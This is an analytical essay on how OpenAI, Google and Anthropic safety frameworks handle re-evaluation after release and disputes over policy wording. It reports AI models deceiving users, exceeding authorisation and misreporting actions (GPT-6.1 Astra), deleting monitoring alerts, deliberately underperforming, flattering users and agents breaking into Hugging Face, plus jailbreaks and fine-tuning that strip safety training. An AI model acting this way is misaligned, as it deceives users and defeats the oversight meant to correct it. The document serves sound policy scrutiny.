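On 28 September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done.

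Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe and misreported its own actions. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Such persistence makes an agent more useful but can also lead it to go beyond what the user allowed. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that reached the internet during training on 20 September.

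The stated reasons for the decision concerned the model's behaviour, which the framework treats mainly as a question of safeguards. Jain did not cite a capability threshold, and dangerous capability alone does not explain the decision. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, with additional safeguards, even though it had designated that model as Critical in cybersecurity.

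OpenAI lists several arguments it can use to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. One is that the model reliably follows instructions, and the framework gives lying to a user as an example of evidence against this. GPT-6.1 Astra's results would have weakened that argument. But OpenAI needs only "one or more" arguments that sufficiently address each known route to severe harm, so it could have relied on monitoring that stops harmful actions or on restricting what the model can reach. The Safety Advisory Group could also have recommended a more limited release.

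On the facts OpenAI disclosed, its framework did not require it to shelve the model. The framework would have required this only if the remaining safeguards no longer sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI did not claim. Misleading a user about a finished task is a serious fault in a product, but by itself it falls far short of the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI appears to have applied a stricter standard than its framework sets. This is evidence of restraint, but the company has not published the level of deception or unauthorised action that would keep a model from release, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later model has to meet the same standard.

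The decision also applied to only one version of the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later generations of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the behaviour it wanted. Under version 2, any frontier model that OpenAI builds this way and plans to release will need its own automated evaluations and Capabilities Report.

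## Re-evaluation after release

A pre-release test measures a model together with the tools, instructions and computing power that the testers gave it. Customers then use the model with other tools and instructions, sometimes for years, while the developer adds features. An estimate of the model's capabilities that was accurate at release can therefore become too low, even if the model's weights don't change. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic differ in what they promise to do about this.

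### How an unchanged model becomes more dangerous

New tools are the simplest way for a model to become more capable after release. A model that can only write text can describe a cyberattack, but with a command line and network access it may be able to carry one out. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so the designation applies to the model together with its tools. One version of the Critical threshold for biology in OpenAI's framework is a model that, once connected to suitable equipment, can complete all the work of making a biological threat without human help. A released model could cross that threshold if another company built a better automated laboratory.

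A model can also do better if it uses more computation on each answer, for instance by reasoning for longer or producing many answers and choosing among them. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on the first of its reasoning benchmarks. The model scored 75.7% in a low-compute setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. As computing gets cheaper, attackers can afford settings that were too expensive for them when the developer ran its tests.

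When users fine-tune a model, they create an altered copy that may have lost some of its training to refuse, while the developer's own copy of the weights stays the same. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues overcame the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

A new jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards, gives users access to an ability that the model already has but that the safeguards were meant to block. If a developer released a dangerous model because it trusted the safeguards, such a jailbreak can matter as much as a gain in capability.

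*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much extra training computation would have produced the same benchmark gain as each of many such improvements. Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. By comparison, Anthropic used to treat a fourfold increase in effective compute as large enough to call for a new assessment. Multiplying the estimates together could overstate the combined gain, because two techniques may correct the same weakness. Since 2023, developers have also built several of these techniques into training, which may leave users less to add.

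*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, provides a more recent comparison. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the task and carries out the model's moves. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps available during a long task.

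A tester who had only the standard harness would have greatly underestimated how close Astra was to mastering the benchmark. But the benchmark doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, and there is no reason to expect every one of them to rise by 37 points. Better handling of information might help a model carry out a long cyberattack but do little for a novice whose main difficulty is practical laboratory work. The scores also don't show an improvement after release, since both came out on the same day. Because the better result depended on OpenAI's own features, OpenAI was well placed to find it before release. Outside evaluators who use the same neutral software for every company's models are more likely to underestimate them.

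### When a change calls for a new test

Google has to repeat its critical capability assessment for a later version of a released model only if two conditions are met. The version must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google must believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

Google checks the first condition when it finishes a post-training run. It compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains can add up to a material one. The comparison uses factors such as the model's origin, size and results on general benchmarks. A version fine-tuned on biology could become more dangerous without improving much on those benchmarks. Google may also run a lighter set of its early warning evaluations, which would be more likely to reveal the change, but it doesn't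 promise to.

The second condition depends on why Google accepted the risk. If it did so because the model was far below every critical level, a large gain in ability weakens that reason. If the model had already reached a critical level and Google was relying on its safeguards, the same gain may make little difference as long as the safeguards still work.

A new jailbreak can meet the second condition without meeting the first. It may invalidate Google's case for the release, but it adds no capability to the model, so the two-part test does not require a new assessment. Under a looser clause that covers such discoveries, Google's risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards "may be updated" based on what it learns from monitoring after release. Google will submit any material change to a safety case for internal review, but it has not committed to making such changes.

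Google tries to reduce the need for later tests by testing a model with the kinds of tools and computing power that people are likely to combine with it. It may also test more often if faster progress makes its safety buffer too small. Its only recurring duty that clearly covers an unchanged model is a promise to periodically assess the remaining risk at the level for stealth and situational awareness, and it gives no interval for these assessments.

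OpenAI's trigger covers more of the ways an unchanged model can become dangerous. It applies to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as allowing users to fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding significant new features. If the change means the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies, OpenAI must repeat the automated evaluations before it deploys the change, which is when a bad result is most useful.

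This duty covers only changes that OpenAI makes. It does not apply when a customer writes better software for an agent or a researcher publishes a more effective way of prompting it, because OpenAI has deployed nothing new. OpenAI does promise to follow developments in elicitation and "reassess our evaluations as needed". That commits it to improving its tests when necessary, but not to running the improved tests on models it has already released. OpenAI considers a single test only a "lower bound" on a model's abilities, which is a reason to retest released models, since an old result becomes less informative whenever elicitation improves.

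OpenAI's framework also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI can recognise such an increase only after some testing, which the framework does not specify.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a duty to re-evaluate on a schedule is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document from May 2026 that describes how it meets its legal obligations. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI prepares a Model Report that records its risk assessment and safeguards. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, it completes a new risk assessment and updates the report as appropriate. The framework's examples include further post-training, riskier integration into OpenAI's systems and a serious incident. This trigger is broader than Google's two-part test, because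 a serious incident can count even if the model's capabilities have not changed.

In addition, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

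To use the first exception, OpenAI must either test whether a model's capabilities have changed or assume that they have not. It says that it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations to check. The second exception depends on a planned release, which OpenAI may cancel. If OpenAI makes its decision on 1 June and expects to release a better model on 25 June, it can leave the old report as it is. If it then cancels the release, its next scheduled decision is on 1 December, although an incident could require an update sooner. Such late cancellations happen, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

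Anthropic has no separate rule for modified models. Apart from the 30-day clause on internal models, it has to publish an analysis between Risk Reports only when it publicly deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. If it gives an existing model a powerful new tool, it could argue that it has deployed a feature rather than a model, and leave the analysis until the next Risk Report.

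Some other developers have made simpler promises. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 commits the company to checking covered models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Microsoft runs general benchmarks first and assesses a model more deeply only if it shows frontier capabilities. Amazon promised in the same month to re-evaluate deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully enhance their capabilities. Microsoft's regular checks can therefore catch improvements made by outsiders, while Amazon's commitment applies only when Amazon itself changes the model. When METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025, it found no timetable for evaluations in xAI's policy.

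| Change after release | OpenAI version 2 | Google 3.1 | Anthropic 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains a new version | New evaluations if it could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Full assessment if both conditions are met | Published analysis if it is significantly more capable |
| The developer adds a major feature or allows fine-tuning | New evaluations if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply | No specific trigger | No clear trigger before the next Risk Report |
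| Outsiders find better tools or prompts | Evaluations reassessed "as needed" | Risk assessment "may be updated" | No specific trigger before the next Risk Report |
| A jailbreak defeats the safeguards | Check the evidence and review the safeguards | Safeguards "may be updated" | Keep protections at least as robust as before; report noteworthy changes |

### Old models in Anthropic's Risk Reports

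In February 2026, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which it described as quantifying risk "across all our deployed models". Each report must cover every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed as of a chosen date, including those that newer models have surpassed. This is an advantage over the Seoul commitments, whose definition of a frontier model can exclude a widely used model once better ones exist.

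Anthropic does not commit to repeating a model's evaluations for each report that covers it. For each model, it must document capability and alignment evaluations, their results and, as appropriate, any other evidence it considered. It also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and lists capability evaluations as one way to do so. But it could include results from a model's release two years earlier and explain why it still considers them adequate.

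Anthropic may also analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the chapter on misalignment begins on page 17. The chapter's section on models other than Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2 starts on page 75 and ends by page 76. This brevity can be reasonable, because if the most capable models cannot carry out a particular kind of sabotage, weaker models probably can't either.

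That argument is less convincing for misuse, because an older model may have lighter safeguards. Anthropic's earlier report distinguishes between ASL-2 and ASL-3 safeguards. If better tools made an ASL-2 model useful for building weapons, strong safeguards on Anthropic's newest models would not prevent that misuse. Testing the older model again would help show whether its own safeguards were still sufficient.

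### The longest reporting gap

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If something changes just after that date, Anthropic can leave it out until the next report.

For example, a report published on 1 March may cover the facts as of 30 January. If Anthropic weakens a safeguard on 31 January, it can leave this out. The next report may appear as late as 1 September, which is 213 days after the change. The delay is shorter if Anthropic publishes more often or chooses a later coverage date for the first report:

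| Time between reports | First report covers facts to publication day | First report covers facts to 30 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, 1 March to 1 June | 91 days | 121 days |
| Six months, 1 March to 1 September | 183 days | 213 days |

Anthropic added the 30-day allowance in July 2026 so that it would not have to incorporate very recent changes at short notice. Its August report, published on the 14th, used the full allowance by covering the situation only up to 15 July. If Anthropic takes the full six months before the next report, a change made on 16 July 2026 may not appear in a Risk Report until 14 February 2027, 213 days later.

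Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but had become "quite a while". However, the allowance accounts for only 30 of the 213 days in the longest gap. Publishing every three months would shorten that gap by 92 days, about three times as much as abolishing the allowance.

Several things could shorten the wait in practice. Anthropic can voluntarily include newer information in a report, though it does not guarantee that this information is complete. It may publish a system card in the meantime, and some laws require developers to report serious incidents. If it releases a significantly more capable model, it has to analyse that model's risks, which may lead it to discuss older models too. None of these would necessarily reveal a new weakness in an existing model. Anthropic also promises to report noteworthy departures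 from the safeguards it has described, but it can generally wait until a later Risk Report to do so.

The 213-day limit applies to facts that Anthropic knows about and has to report. If a released model has become more dangerous because users found better tools, and Anthropic has not tested it again, the next report may repeat the old results, and the delay then has no fixed limit. Anthropic could realistically be late to notice such a change. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, Anthropic acknowledged in a November 2026 filing that it had not always immediately noticed major accelerations in its own model development. It would probably find improvements made by customers harder to notice, because it cannot fully observe their software.

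### Checking safeguards while people use the model

After release, a developer can learn a good deal by observing how people use the model, without repeating its capability tests. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page describes regular updates to its usage policy and classifiers, based on how people use its models. Outsiders can report jailbreaks by email or earn rewards for finding flaws in the classifiers. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it monitored frontier models across most of its external deployments, but it did not commit to a minimum share.

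According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build an internal method for testing its protections against biological weapons that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. On 6 October it declared the goal achieved, almost three months before its deadline.

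This testing is well suited to released models because an automated system can try new attacks every day, while a bounty depends on who takes part. But Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result itself. Matching the bounty hunters also does not show that the classifiers would stop a state-sponsored team, the kind of attacker Anthropic hopes to stay ahead of. Attacks can also measure the classifiers' strength only where Anthropic has switched them on.

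Anthropic disclosed a failure of that kind in its August Risk Report. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the classifiers had not covered contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026. They were therefore still off for contractors when Anthropic published its February report, and in August the company downgraded its February verdict.

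The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the danger, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public and most of their conversations presumably had nothing to do with weapons. The length of the lapse is more informative. For 11 months, a large body of use lacked a protection that Anthropic treated as central, and the company wrote one Risk Report without correcting its assessment. The reporting system did eventually work, in that Anthropic revised its published judgement, but a routine check that every route to a model passes through the classifiers would have been a more direct way to catch the problem.

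### The GPT-4o update

A model's behaviour can also change without any notable change in its capabilities, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already released several major updates to it under the same name. Another update, which reached users by 25 April, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April.

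In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had looked good in its automated evaluations and that people in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update. It later said it would treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch.

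OpenAI released the update ten days after publishing version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The framework would have required new capability evaluations if the update had caused an unexpectedly significant increase in capability, but a tendency to flatter is not a capability in that sense. OpenAI had also just removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that the risks did not meet its criteria for severe harm. Even a full set of tests on biology, cyberattacks and self-improvement would probably have found nothing unusual.

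The other companies' current rules would probably do no better. The first part of Google's test covers capabilities and performance. A more capable model triggers Anthropic's duty to publish an analysis of a released model between Risk Reports, though the analysis may also cover the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave.

Sycophancy in a chatbot is far less serious than the harms these policies are meant to prevent, so the episode does not show that the Preparedness Framework failed at its task. But some catastrophic risks also depend on behaviour. An update that made an agent more willing to deceive its users or ignore limits on its authority could make it much more dangerous without changing its scores on capability tests. OpenAI cited such problems when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although its framework did not require new tests for a change in behaviour alone.

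In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI now includes harmful manipulation among the risks it manages, and argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than evaluations beforehand. The GPT-4o episode gives that view some support, because the model's flattery became obvious within days of release after the tests had missed it. But users could see the flattery in their own conversations, where they would not have seen that a model had become more useful to someone building a weapon.

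### What follows a bad finding

A developer that discovers a problem after release has several options short of withdrawing the model. It can train a classifier to block a new jailbreak, turn off a dangerous tool, stop offering fine-tuning, limit each customer's usage, or restrict some abilities to trusted customers. The least disruptive remedy depends on what changed. Disabling a feature can remove the danger it introduced, but it won't help if customers have built their own equivalent.

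OpenAI's framework requires the company to review safeguards that seem to be failing. In an urgent case, the Safety Advisory Group can process the report quickly, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. The review could lead OpenAI to withdraw the model, but the framework doesn't name any finding that would require withdrawal or set a deadline for the review.

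OpenAI's general rule that a model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it might still require withdrawal in some cases. If deployment means the continuing act of offering a model, OpenAI would have to restore failed safeguards or stop offering the model. If deployment means the release itself, OpenAI satisfied the rule on release day. The word "before" favours reading deployment as the release, but the rule's purpose favours the continuing sense, since a model with failed safeguards is as dangerous to the public as a new model released without any.

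Google's policy is similarly ambiguous. Its conditions for acceptable risk apply to "further development or deployment", and "further" could include keeping the model available. On that reading, a model that no longer meets the conditions should not stay in general use. But Google does not say how quickly it would act or whether it would keep serving existing customers while it repaired the safeguards.

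Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of the version 1.0 clause that required Anthropic to stop deploying a model to new customers if testers had underestimated it. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do about deployment. The conditional promises in Appendix A concern delay, which is poorly suited to a model already on sale. Outside those promises, any pause is at Anthropic's discretion.

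xAI did address shutdown directly in its framework of August 2025. If keeping a system running would unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, the company may shut it down temporarily while it works out a more targeted response. As with much of xAI's policy, the wording permits the step without requiring it.

Companies have practical reasons to avoid an automatic withdrawal rule. Hospitals, software firms and other customers may depend on a model, so shutting it down suddenly can itself cause harm. A false alarm would cause the same disruption as a real one. These reasons support a graduated response, such as blocking new customers first and giving existing ones a fixed period to move. They are weaker reasons for leaving the response unspecified, because customers could prepare for a rule they knew in advance.

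Rolling back GPT-4o was comparatively easy because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and could replace the faulty version with an earlier one that people already knew. A rollback would not have worked if the earlier version had the same problem, as might happen with a jailbreak that works on a whole family of models.

A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. People who have downloaded them can use the model indefinitely, remove its safeguards and add new tools. OpenAI therefore treats publishing weights as a change that can require new evaluations, and calls for its testers to fine-tune the model beforehand as an attacker might. Google can approve an open release despite weaker security if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The assessment before an open release has to account for improvements that outsiders may make years later, because the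 developer cannot enforce new restrictions on copies already in circulation.

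## Who interprets the policy and how disputes over its wording have gone

Phrases such as "large-scale" and "significantly more capable" determine whether a developer has a duty. No outside body rules on their meaning before a release, so the company that wrote them interprets them, often while preparing a model that a strict reading would hold back.

### Who settles doubtful wording

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. On other questions about the text, such as which safeguards a model needs, the group can only make recommendations. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve for one year at a time, so a member who keeps interpreting unclear clauses strictly must rely on being reappointed by the leaders whose launches those interpretations delay.

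Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy made one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the text. Under version 3.4, the officer still approves deployment decisions. Google leaves its decisions on risk to the "appropriate governance function". GovAI has criticised Google for not explaining what happens when internal teams disagree, and the criticism applies equally to disagreements about what a clause means.

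People who interpret a policy inside a company work under commercial pressure. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. He had some reason to stress the old policy's drawbacks, since he was explaining why the company had dropped its binding commitments. But the incentive he describes would exist at any company that judges its own models.

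### Who may change the text

A company can also rewrite a clause it finds unclear or inconvenient. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to leadership, which decides. The framework sets no notice period for changes. OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" the text at least once a year, but the review need not lead to any changes.

Anthropic had somewhat stricter rules when it amended its policy in 2025. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect, but could apply it the next day. It has also promised to log all further changes on a public page and in the policy's changelog.

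An amendment can settle an ambiguity openly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, which took effect 37 days after version 3.0. Research also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without progress doubling. The threshold will therefore probably take longer to reach under the meaning Anthropic chose, though Anthropic said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance.

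### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI handled an ambiguity differently when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, describes the release as the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the indicative thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests. In one, which involves attacking emulated networks, it succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI did not consider these results proof that the model had reached the High level, but it could not rule that out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

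For a model at that level, the framework's table of thresholds calls for safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI was monitoring its employees' use of Codex, but asynchronously, without checking each action before the model took it. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

In a note in the system card, OpenAI explained why it did not think the framework required more. It had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could be read to mean that every model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

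The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, as Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The California law, which took effect in January, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the meaning of one table entry had become a legal question. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

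#### What the text supports

OpenAI's reading relies on the risk description in the column next to the safeguards. According to that description, models that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's control of all other risks "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant for the risk described beside it. If a model cannot act alone for long, the misalignment safeguards have little to guard against. OpenAI also chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm.

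The Midas Project bases its reading on the safeguards column itself, where the entry begins with "Require" and has one condition, that the internal deployment is large-scale. OpenAI could have added a second condition about autonomy in the same line but did not.

Two other passages favour the stricter reading. The framework's separate entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. A model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy would therefore already need a report. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement in the cyber entry adds little except the standard that the safeguards must meet and the stage at which they apply.

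The appendix on misalignment is more damaging to OpenAI's case. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has sufficiently minimised the risk from a misaligned model. The framework thus already lets OpenAI argue that a model cannot act alone, but OpenAI would have to make that argument with evidence in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess, whereas under OpenAI's reading the same argument removes the need for the report.

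The stricter reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's is a reasonable account of what the safeguards are for. The two readings differ less in practice than they first appear to, since OpenAI could have met the stricter requirement by showing in a report that the model lacked autonomy. But the framework suggests supporting such a claim with evaluations of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust ones.

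#### Whether the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI based its conclusion on proxy tests, such as TerminalBench, and on the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that this evidence could not establish that the model lacked autonomy, because OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

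The results in the system card are mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. But OpenAI thought the model's performance in the emulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

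In one emulated network, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts its own attack had set off. The risk column describes this ability to bypass monitoring. However, the testers had asked for an attack, so the episode demonstrates the model's ability but provides little evidence of what it would do unprompted.

Apollo Research found that the model rarely deceived people covertly but sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities in fields such as biology and chemistry. This underperformance makes a low score on a proxy test less reassuring, although Apollo did not find it in tests of autonomy.

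OpenAI therefore treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It acted as if the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but acted as if the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that well. In OpenAI's defence, the model had passed every cyber threshold the company had set, and there was no comparable threshold for autonomy. But without such a threshold, OpenAI had a poor basis for claiming that the model fell below one.

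Anthropic faced a similar problem in the same week. Its policy at the time required a written case about misalignment risks once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that this conclusion relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. OpenAI could have done the same for autonomy by writing the disputed report while maintaining that the framework did not require one.

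#### How the dispute ended

Several outside readers rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. Ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified cyber as the only category that triggered misalignment safeguards, but this passing remark does not settle whether autonomy was a further condition.

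The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. This criticism holds on either reading. OpenAI noticed the problem before it published the system card and had a procedure for amending its framework, but it left the text unchanged and explained its intended meaning in the system card.

The dispute has produced no public ruling. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented these safeguards. The agents had attacked for three days, which made it harder to argue that OpenAI's newest models lacked long-range autonomy. If the models had that autonomy,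 OpenAI would need the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment even under its own reading of the policy.

In February, OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. On 19 August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still preparing the next version.

### Similar disputes at Google and xAI

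Gallagher, who describes The Midas Project's findings, gives two further examples. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson answered that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run additional safety evaluations before the launch.

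A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. The benchmark score alone cannot prove this, because an unchanged model may score much higher when it uses more computation on each answer, as OpenAI's o3 did. But whether the clause applies depends on how much performance has improved, whatever the cause, and a rise from 31% to 85% is hard to dismiss as immaterial. In that case, whether Google kept its promise depends on what the additional evaluations covered.

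The dispute over xAI shows that a policy can set a precise threshold and still leave unclear which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as an agent than in conversation, since an agent can act.

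### Two amendments at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic changed its policy twice in the two months before it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March, dropped a promise to define the evaluations for each safety level before reaching it. As Anthropic approached ASL-3, that promise would have required it to work out how to recognise a model that needed even stronger safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

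The same amendment partly delivered what the old promise was meant to secure, by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes and dividing the threshold for AI research into two. But a threshold is easier to apply fairly if the developer has chosen the test in advance. Without the old promise, Anthropic could design the test after seeing what the model could do. Its public summary of version 2.1 describes the additions and the new promise but leaves out the old promise.

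Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the activation, and changed a footnote about which attackers ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called this a minor revision, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk lay mainly elsewhere.

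That argument may well be right, but the timing weakens it because outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had improved its analysis or found that it could not meet the old standard. The company could have removed much of the doubt by stating whether its security would have met the earlier wording.

In July 2024, before either amendment, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a broader criticism. They predicted that companies would easily discard such policies once the policies became inconvenient, since investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. The 2025 amendments support this only in part, because Anthropic later activated costly safeguards, but the February 2026 rewrite fits the prediction better.

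A notice period would have made the May amendment less suspect. If Anthropic had needed to wait 90 days before relaxing a requirement, the new footnote would have taken effect on 12 August 2025, and the old one would still have applied to the activation. Such a rule would delay correcting real mistakes, but a company could exempt amendments that make its policy stricter.

### Checks short of law

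Employees are most likely to notice a strained reading of the policy, since they can see the test results and deployment plans. At OpenAI, staff can ask for a summary of a model's results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations, which the company promises to track and "appropriately investigate". If it substantiates a report, it must take corrective action, but the framework does not require it to tell the public.

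In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation, a month after introducing it internally. The policy added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An informal route suits disputes over wording because an employee may suspect an interpretation is wrong without being ready to accuse anyone.

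Boards can overrule an interpretation of the policy if they learn about it, but OpenAI's framework doesn't automatically send disputed interpretations to the board. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would make the group's interpretation binding, although leadership would still appoint its members.

Anthropic's trust gained some independent power in April 2026. Under version 3.2 of the policy, the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, must receive regular briefings, and can approve the company's choice of reviewers. The trust and the board also share the power to approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors.

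Anthropic plans to have Risk Reports externally reviewed for models that reach the threshold for automated AI research. Below that threshold, a review happens if the trust asks for one or the company volunteers. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the doubling threshold, so review appears to have become mandatory.

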